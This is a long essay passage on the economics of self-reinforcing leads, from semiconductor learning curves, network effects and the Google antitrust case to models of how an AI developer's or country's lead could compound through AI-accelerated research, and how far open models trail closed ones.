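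Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied 32 makers of DRAMs, the main memory chips in computers, between 1974 and 1992. Practice matters greatly in making them, because as many as 90 per cent of the chips can be faulty when production of a new type begins, and fewer than 10 per cent later. The firms did not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares, using a model of how the firms competed. They found an average learning rate of 20 per cent.

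A firm learned about a third as much from each chip a rival made as from each of its own, with no clear difference between domestic and foreign rivals. Since a firm's rivals together usually made more than three times as many chips as it did, it learned more from their production than from its own. Suppose, in the example above, that each chip a rival makes counts as 0.3 of a firm's own. The leader then has the experience of 8.3 million chips and the follower that of 3.4 million. Their costs are $5.06 and $6.74, so the follower's are only 33 per cent higher. The study could not show how the knowledge spread, but engineers probably spread it by changing jobs and talking to each other.

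Experience making one generation of DRAM memory chips clearly helped firms make the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven firms entered and five left. Many Americans feared that Japan could subsidise one generation and stay ahead permanently, but each generation lasted only three to five years, and Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from such a policy might be short-lived. Intel sold the first successful DRAM in 1970 and gave up the business in 1985.

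*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the falling cost of chips to deliberate efforts to reduce faults, not to increased production alone. It also finds that firms lose some of what they have learned when they move a new process away from where they developed it.

### Why users attract more users

A telephone is useless to its only owner but becomes more useful as other people get one, which economists call a network effect. Ten owners can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of users roughly quadruples the number of possible connections. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it. The effect can also work through other businesses, as when a phone with many buyers attracts programmers, whose apps then attract more buyers.

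Counting pairs of users exaggerates the leader's advantage, because most people want to reach only a few dozen others. If a group of friends all move to a smaller service, they lose little. They can also use both services for a while.

A search engine improves with use because it records what people click. If most people who type a certain phrase skip the first result and choose the third, the engine can move the third one up. Suppose a leader gets ten times as many searches as a follower. For a common phrase, the leader might have a million searches and the follower 100,000, so both can measure very accurately what share of people choose a particular result. For a rare phrase, the leader might have 100 searches and the follower ten. If half of all searchers would choose the result, the leader's estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points and the follower's by about 16. Better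 answers to rare questions then bring the leader more users, who attract advertisers, whose money pays for engineers.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how chance could decide which of two technologies wins. Here is a small version of his model. People choose one at a time between two video formats. Half of them prefer A, which is worth 10 to them if nobody else has it, while B is worth 5. For the other half it is the reverse. Each earlier buyer of a format adds 2 to its value, perhaps because shops stock more films for it. The buyers arrive in random order:

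| Buyer | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Buys | Total buyers of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | A | 12 | 5 | A | 2 and 0 |
| 3 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | A | 16 | 7 | A | 4 and 1 |
| 6 | B | 13 | 12 | A | 5 and 1 |

The sixth buyer prefers B but buys A because so many others have it. Once either format is three buyers ahead, every later buyer chooses it. With these numbers, this happens after nine buyers on average, and the two formats are equally likely to win.

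Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies could not easily undo such a result. A subsidy just above 1 would have persuaded the sixth buyer to choose B. After 100 buyers, 99 of whom had chosen A, persuading someone who prefers B to buy it would take a subsidy of more than 191. The winner can also be the worse technology. If each buyer of B had added 2.5 to its value instead of 2, these six people would have made the same choices, but after 100 buyers, everyone would have been better off if all 100 had chosen B.

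A slightly better copy of A would fail, because a new format could displace A only if it were worth more than 200 to its first buyer. A was worth only 10 to its first buyer.

### The dispute over QWERTY

Arthur and the economic historian Paul David both used the QWERTY keyboard as an example of an inferior technology that won. IIASA, the research institute where Arthur wrote the first version of his model, gives the VHS video format as another example, because it beat the technologically better Betamax.

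Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY keyboard layout is worse than its rival, Dvorak. Dvorak's supporters relied on a 1944 US Navy test, which reported that typists who switched to Dvorak became up to 75 per cent faster. But the navy compared dissimilar groups of typists and measured their progress differently. It compared the Dvorak group's speeds on the first and last days of training, but used averages of the first four and last four days for the QWERTY group, which made that group's progress look smaller.

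*The Dvorak keyboard layout*, from Interesting Thing of the Day, describes a 1956 government test that found QWERTY at least as efficient as Dvorak. The test had only ten typists in each group, and critics accused it of bias. The economist Ricard Torres argued in 2013 that Dvorak has definite advantages, so the question is not completely settled.

Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the claim that markets lock in bad products. Their objection is less reassuring for a trailing firm, because lock-in can also protect a leader whose product is good. VHS tapes recorded for longer than Betamax tapes, and many buyers wanted that more than a sharper picture. VHS kept its lead until the DVD, a different technology, replaced it.

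### Leaders that lost their markets

A page about Arthur at the Santa Fe Institute uses Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista to illustrate lock-in. But Facebook and Google started later than the rivals they beat, so these cases also show that a leader can lose despite having more users.

Myspace had more American visitors than Facebook until 2009. News Corp bought Myspace as part of a $580 million deal in 2005 and sold it for about $35 million in 2011. Facebook started at a single university and spread from campus to campus, so new members found their friends already there even while Myspace was much larger. Google beat AltaVista by ranking pages according to how many other pages linked to them. The links were on the public web, so having more users did not help AltaVista collect them.

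Nokia sold about half the world's smartphones in 2007, when Apple released the iPhone. By 2013 its share was about 3 per cent. Nokia had long experience in making phones cheaply, but buyers now cared more about touch screens and apps.

Microsoft's Internet Explorer accounted for over 90 per cent of web browsing in the early 2000s. Microsoft then released no major new version for five years, and by 2012 Google's Chrome had overtaken it. Chrome entered later and did the same job better. Most websites worked in either browser, so people lost little by switching.

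Facebook's network protected it less against TikTok, which mainly shows people videos by strangers and so can attract users whose friends have not joined. The Federal Trade Commission had accused Facebook's owner, Meta, of holding an illegal monopoly. In November 2025 a judge ruled against the commission, largely because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. An appeals court will hear the case in January 2027.

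### The case against Google search

Google handled about 80 per cent of American searches in 2009 and almost 90 per cent in 2020. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had about 6 per cent in 2020, although Microsoft was one of the few companies rich enough to keep funding a direct competitor to Google.

The US government and eleven states sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. For more than a decade Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it their default search engine. These payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. Mehta found that the agreements kept rivals from getting enough searches to improve their products and discouraged others from entering the market. The agreements also helped Google earn monopoly profits from advertising, which paid for more such agreements. Google's position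 therefore came partly from these agreements, as well as from users attracting more users.

In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (September 2025), Judge Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and AI assistant. He also ordered Google to share some of its search index and data on user behaviour with qualified competitors, and to supply them with search results and advertisements while they build their own systems. But he let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* reports that Mehta thought a ban on payments would badly hurt the companies that received them, but was prepared to reconsider it if competition did not recover.

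The government asked for restrictions of up to ten years, Google asked for three, and Mehta chose six. The two sides then disagreed about what he meant, so he issued a final judgment in December 2025, as Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) explains.

### Competition from AI assistants

By September 2025 no existing rival had taken market share from Google, and no new search engine had entered the market. Judge Mehta avoided the harshest remedies partly because he thought AI chatbots might take share from Google where other search engines had not, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) reported.

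Google was itself a follower in chatbots. It estimated in March 2025 that OpenAI's ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app about 140 million. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google searches in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2 per cent since Google began showing AI-written answers above its results. People also still used search engines for most of their shopping searches, which attract advertisers.

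Chatbots also depend on search engines. A model's training data goes out of date, so the chatbot looks up current pages and bases its answer on them, which engineers call grounding. OpenAI asked Google for search results to use for grounding, and Google refused. Quality problems with other suppliers' results led OpenAI to build its own index, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia.

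Competitors were still waiting for Google's help more than a year after Mehta ordered it. He expressed concern about the delays at a hearing in October 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November a technical committee told him that Google could supply results to AI companies while blocking grounding (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). An AI company could then presumably show people Google's results but not use them to write its own answers.

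Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*). The states want a ban on payments for default placement, because Google could otherwise use the proceeds of its past conduct to buy future defaults (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The appeal court will hear arguments in both this case and the Meta case in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

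### Direct followers, new products and courts

Rivals with a similar product did best when users could switch easily and the leader had neglected its own product, as Microsoft had with Internet Explorer. When the leader kept improving, as Google did, even a rich imitator gained little. Apple, TikTok and the early Google competed on things that the leader's accumulated advantage did little to improve. Each new generation of DRAM chips similarly weakened the advantage that makers had built up on the previous one, though AI that helps to build its own successor might carry its maker's advantage from one generation to the next.

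These examples overrepresent leaders that fell, because a famous company's collapse attracts more attention than another year of dominance. Windows has run most of the world's desktop computers for more than thirty years. Rivals never took that market from Microsoft, but phones made desktops less important.

Courts can also make imitation easier. The American government sued AT&T in 1974 and broke it up in 1984. Until then AT&T had owned most local telephone networks, which other long-distance companies needed to reach their customers. After the breakup, the local companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms, and AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to just over half in 1995. Mehta's order to share search data has a similar purpose, but judges have recently been reluctant to break companies up. In September 2026 another judge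 declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange and imposed rules on its conduct instead, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

Self-reinforcing leads were therefore more likely to end through a change of technology or legal action than through imitation alone, but legal action is slow. The AT&T case took ten years to produce a break-up, and the Google search case will be more than six years old when the appeal judges hear it. Both periods are longer than a generation of memory chips lasted in the 1980s.

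## How an AI lead could compound

Leading in one generation of memory chips usually gave a company little help in the next. AI may be different, because a good AI system can help build a better one. If that help becomes large enough, the leading developer's advantage in ability could grow much larger even if its lead in months stayed the same.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every D months and a follower trails the leader by L months. The leader's ability has doubled L/D times since it was at the follower's current level, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D).

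| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a four-month lag | Leader's advantage with a one-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 2 times |

One common measure of AI capability is the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has found that this length now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven. A leader four months ahead might therefore have AI that can finish 16-hour tasks when the follower's can finish 8-hour ones. Doubling the task length does not make the leader twice as rich or twice as good at attacking computer networks.

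Faster progress increases the leader's advantage only if the lag shrinks by a smaller proportion than the doubling time. If the doubling time falls from four months to one and the lag also falls from four months to one, the leader is still only twice as far along. The lag might shrink because a fixed set of secrets keeps the leader ahead for less time when the whole field speeds up, as Kokotajlo's correction to his own argument suggests. But a follower may also have to install chips and run long experiments, and AI may not speed those up as much.

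Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research. The scenario measures ability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering of AI systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and three months to cover the second. Under Gan's equations, a follower six months behind would start 0.06 below the leader. When the leader reached 1, the follower would be at about 0.29, so the gap in ability would be twelve times as large even though the follower was still six months behind.

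Gan expects the follower's six-month lag to change, because the follower also copies the leader. In his scenario, copying closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from another group's scenario.

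### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In his Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson applies the same reasoning to whole economies. Economies now grow roughly exponentially, so if two grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. That might change if AI and robots could do all human work. A country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as its economy got bigger.

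Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic equation, in which Y₀ is the economy's size at the start and k is a constant:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of k times its current size. If k is 0.0003 a year, an economy of 100 at first grows by 3 per cent a year and an economy of 50 by 1.5 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
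| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 10 | 143 | 59 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

Both economies move along the same curve, with the smaller one always 33 years and four months behind. The ratio rises only because the larger economy grows more and more in that time. A lag of four months would have the same effect later on the curve. The leader would be 1.3 times as large as the follower a year before the equation reached infinity, twice as large four months before and five times as large one month before.

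No real economy can become infinite, so the equation can hold only for a while. Davidson thinks output might eventually double in weeks, but he notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

Trade weakens his argument considerably. If countries trade freely, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they traded with each other but not with it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow such a bloc. AI is unlikely to raise the American share that far, as the comparison with industrial Britain showed, but the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

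Such a bloc would also have to do without some foreign goods. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The bloc would still have more than half of the world's remaining output. If its economy could double within weeks, it would recover quickly, and it could negotiate better terms of trade by threatening to stop trading.

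Davidson is least sure about copying. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph showing how performance improved when the model did more computing on each answer, and the announcement alone helped others reproduce the model. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can train their own models on its output, and foreign buyers can take apart any chip or robot they buy.

The leader might build up foreign industry by selling its AI's advice abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by, for example, telling German workers how to make better robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots in Germany too. A government that wanted to keep the lead would have to ban such sales.

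Members of a victorious bloc might also fear that some of their partners would later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equally rich people joined together and outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and within a single country the government could stop a faction from breaking away.

This is why his tentative conclusion depends on a concerted effort to stop copying. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also try. Davidson's argument is more convincing for a determined alliance than for a single company or an ordinary trading nation, because an alliance has both a large enough economy and some means of restricting exports.

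### The RAND model of economic dominance

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) examines when a temporary lead in AI becomes permanent. He uses the title term for a situation in which the leader's economic lead over the follower keeps growing by itself, so that the follower can no longer restore the balance. The term refers to wealth, and he leaves open whether the leader could turn that wealth into military or political power.

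He follows three gaps between the leader and the follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. He measures them in logarithms, so a gap of 0.5 means that the leader is 1.65 times as far along and a gap of 1 means 2.7 times. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- Change in technology gap = λₓ × technology gap + β × deployment gap
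- Change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ_z × deployment gap − τ × hardware shortage
- Change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λₕ × hardware gap

The three λ terms describe how a gap changes on its own. They are negative if copying and competition shrink the gap, and λₓ is positive if better AI directly helps the leader improve its AI. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how much AI use increases as AI improves. μ is how much of a higher income goes into hardware. The hardware shortage is the amount by which the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, or zero if there is enough hardware.

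If hardware is plentiful and both λₓ and λ_z are negative, the leader still pulls away when:

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

The leader learns how to improve its AI by using it widely, and better AI gets wider use. If this feedback loop is stronger than the forces that shrink the two gaps, the gaps grow, even if the AI does not improve itself. Sytsma gives example settings for a "scaling wall", in which AI progress is hard to build on, and for a "flywheel", in which use and improvement strongly reinforce each other.

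| | Scaling wall | Flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λₓ | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| λ_z | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| β × ρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| λₓ × λ_z | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Result | The gaps shrink | The gaps grow |

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps are both 0.5. With the scaling wall, the technology gap shrinks at a rate of 0.1 a year (−0.125 + 0.025). With the flywheel, it grows at a rate of 0.35 a year (−0.1 + 0.45), and because both gaps grow in proportion to their size, they double in about a year.

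A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel but does not stop it. The leader can then use only as much AI as its hardware allows, so the gaps grow if β × μ > λₓ × (λₕ + μ). In Sytsma's flywheel, λₕ is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, which gives 0.09 on the left and 0.02 on the right. The gaps therefore still widen, doubling about every four and a half years in the long run. The leader gets richer, buys more hardware and learns more from using it, which makes it richer still. Google's profits similarly paid for the agreements that protected those profits.

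### What the simulations found

Most of these quantities are unknown, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The two economies converged in about 21 per cent of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, and in the rest the gap widened more slowly.

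A longer head start made little difference to whether the economies converged, but it made the other outcomes more extreme. If investors could move money quickly to wherever it was most productive, a three-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46 per cent of runs, and a 24-month head start did so in 62 per cent.

Technology directly reinforced itself, meaning λₓ was positive, in 96 per cent of the hundredfold outcomes. But Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about 62 per cent of all his runs. Had he drawn it from −0.3 to 0.1, it would have been positive in only 25 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not real-world probabilities.

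Comparing runs with and without self-reinforcing technology is more informative. His ranges imply that about 2,500 runs had it, and 1,942 of those, or nearly four in five, reached a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 runs would have lacked it, and only 82 of those, or about one in eighteen, reached that gap. In 80 of the 82, the leader got there by reinvesting its income in hardware. The flywheel alone produced the gap in only two runs. Its condition was easy to meet with his ranges, but leaders that used AI more and more soon ran short of hardware.

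Sytsma then let the follower act once the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. The follower could respond with denial, by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and slowing the growth of its hardware, or with containment, by using standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold outcomes that the follower averted.

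| Follower's action | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |

Late action worked poorly against self-reinforcing technology because the follower attacked the leader's hardware and sales, while the growth came from the leader's research. Acting earlier helped, but even strong, early denial averted only about a quarter of these outcomes. Sytsma also set in advance how much each action would weaken the leader. A real follower could impose denial only if it controlled something the leader could not easily replace.

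The equations also make runaway leads more likely by keeping the strength of copying constant. Sytsma notes that if followers copied more as they fell further behind, the gap would become very large but not grow without limit. He also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that its owners can control it.

### Can AI software keep speeding up its own improvement?

Sytsma based his upper limit for λₓ on work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who in 2025 described a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and progress accelerates without more hardware. Recent software improvements have been worth a doubling of computing power about every six months. In Eth and Davidson's scenarios, automating AI research would make this three to six times as fast, cutting the doubling time to one or two months. A leader four months ahead of its rivals would then have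 software 4 to 16 times as advanced as theirs, instead of 1.6 times.

Sytsma estimated one country's lasting advantage from these scenarios by assuming that half of the software progress would matter for the quality of its AI and that a quarter of the speed-up would survive copying. He says he chose these fractions for simplicity. If only an eighth survived, his upper limit for λₓ would be about half as high.

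Automating research would not necessarily make progress accelerate indefinitely. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion might not happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

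Software can be measured by its algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half as much computing power. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the amount of new improvement per month by more than 1 per cent. A rise in efficiency may make the next discovery easier or, more often, harder. It also produces more capable AI, which can do more of the research.

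If the direct effect is 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency, and the effect through better AI is also 0.4, the total is 0.8. Because this is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. If the effect through better AI rises to 0.8, the total is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time. In industries from farming to semiconductors, researchers have found the direct effect to be well below 1, which is why steady progress has needed ever more researchers. Whether AI progress accelerates therefore depends on how much research the AI itself can do.

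A shortage of computing power for experiments could keep that contribution small. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of its models and the rest on experiments and similar work. If a thousand AI researchers have to share the chips that a hundred humans used before, they may spend most of their time waiting for results. Two economists tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

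Some improvements also help only when developers train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found efficiency rose by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and 1.5 times for small ones. If that pattern continues, AI could invent methods that do little until someone builds more data centres.

AI may also be much better at some parts of the work than at others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making it free would save only another $5 million. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall unless AI could also improve the other process.

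Even a brief spurt of progress could matter to a rival. Suppose ability normally doubles every four months, but the leader's doubles every month for four months. A follower four months behind would go from half the leader's ability to a sixteenth. If the follower then went through the same spurt, it would be back to half four months later. The leader would have only a few months to use its larger advantage, though with AI that might be enough.

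There are ways around some of these limits. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, though building data centres takes longer than writing software. AI could also help create better training data. A system that is good only at narrow, easily checked tasks might discover a way for models to learn from much less experience, which would improve them at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues still think acceleration is more likely to come first in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

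Politics could slow the process too. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI is already accelerating its own progress. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. They estimate that efficiency and total research effort (people and computing power combined) have both been tripling every year. Doubling the effort therefore roughly doubles the efficiency.

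The loop sustains itself only if the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency at least double the research effort, which works out to about 15 per cent more effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower than 15 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

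This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, but they also list a tenfold estimate that covers every stage of building a model. If efficiency rose tenfold a year while research effort only tripled, the threshold would be about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough.

But 9 per cent is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineers' work is only part of research. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A gain of 2 times over 16 points is about 4 per cent a point, which is too low to pass even the lower test. So AI's acceleration of its own progress was probably not yet self-sustaining, although Cunningham and colleagues think each point adds more to research than it used to. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much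 more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders need evidence from inside the companies. In one public test, AI systems try to reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. But the test does not measure how well AI can choose what to study, which an AI company also has to do.

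According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted. Anthropic also said that no AI system had yet designed its successor entirely by itself. The increase in code does not mean that research grew eightfold, because AI can write long programs for experiments that turn out to be useless.

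A better test of research ability is whether AI can decide what to do next. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's. Claude's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web. This is a substantial improvement in five months, but Anthropic chose the moments, and picking one good step is easier than running a project for months.

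OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company found the systems at least somewhat useful. But OpenAI did not give the share itself, so it could have risen from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent, or from a much smaller figure to one that was still negligible.

Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are also hard to trust. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers were slower with AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warns that people answer surveys about such speed-ups inaccurately. METR also criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before it automates all of it. A company that watches only for full automation might therefore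 miss the point at which its lead starts to compound.

Forecasters disagree about how soon that could happen. In August 2025, METR asked whether effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median forecast was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His estimate is not directly comparable with the others, since AI could build a successor without tripling the pace of progress.

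*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to disclose how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and how many technical advances come from AI. Without such figures, a follower might not learn that the leader was accelerating until the gap was large. Sytsma's simulations suggest that the follower could do little about it by then.

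## How closely AI followers trail, and which checks might hold

In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight AI models were about as capable as the best closed models had been four months earlier, though on some tests the lag was seven months. Followers keep up partly by copying the leader, which gets harder if the leader keeps its best model to itself or has far more computing power. Followers might constrain a leader by threatening nuclear retaliation, sabotaging its work or cutting off its chips, but researchers disagree about whether any of these would work against very advanced AI.

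### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take a new open model's score and find the earliest closed model that did at least as well. In June 2026 the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). But the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is counted from when closed models reached 51, so it doesn't measure how long open models will take to reach 60.

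The research organisation Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from five months earlier, scored 153.5. These scores are uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which covers the scores of closed models from August 2025 to April 2026.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, some easy enough for a data analyst and some hard enough to need an expert. It also had models attack simulated company networks.

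| Test | Open models from | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, earlier estimate | Before 2026 | 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch AI's index, later estimate | January–May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| Epoch AI's test on photos of furniture assembly | 2026 | About 7 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | January–September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's 70 hacking tasks | April–June 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
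| AISI's simulated network attack | June 2026 | Just under 7 months |

The lag seems to have shrunk in hacking and grown slightly in general ability, but a one-month change is small given how uncertain the scores are. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier estimated the general lag at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

The network attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight than the 70 tasks because the test used only a few networks, and nobody was defending them.

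### Why public tests can understate the gap

Outsiders can only compare models they can use, so the lag they see may differ from the real one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) mentions that an undisclosed OpenAI model came second in a world programming final in 2025. If a leader uses each new model privately for three months before releasing it, and the follower releases its own after one month, a public lag of four months means a real lag of six.

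An average lag can also hide a sudden jump. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its lag of four to seven months does not predict when open models will match them. In a later test, AISI and its American counterpart measured how far each model could get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The open model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

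Benchmarks, or standard tests, also saturate, meaning that once most models answer nearly every question correctly, the scores can no longer show which is better. If the leader scores 99 per cent and the follower 97, they look almost equal, although the follower makes three times as many mistakes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI leads do not last, partly because the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Those figures came from people choosing between chatbots' answers, so they would reflect only differences that ordinary users could see.

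Developers can also train their models on questions like those in public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, which would turn a lag of four months into nearly eight. But the private figure may be too high, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

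### How followers catch up

Followers can do much of their catching up without spying, because developers publish many of their methods. The Modern War Institute attributes recent advances, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, largely to the open release of earlier models.

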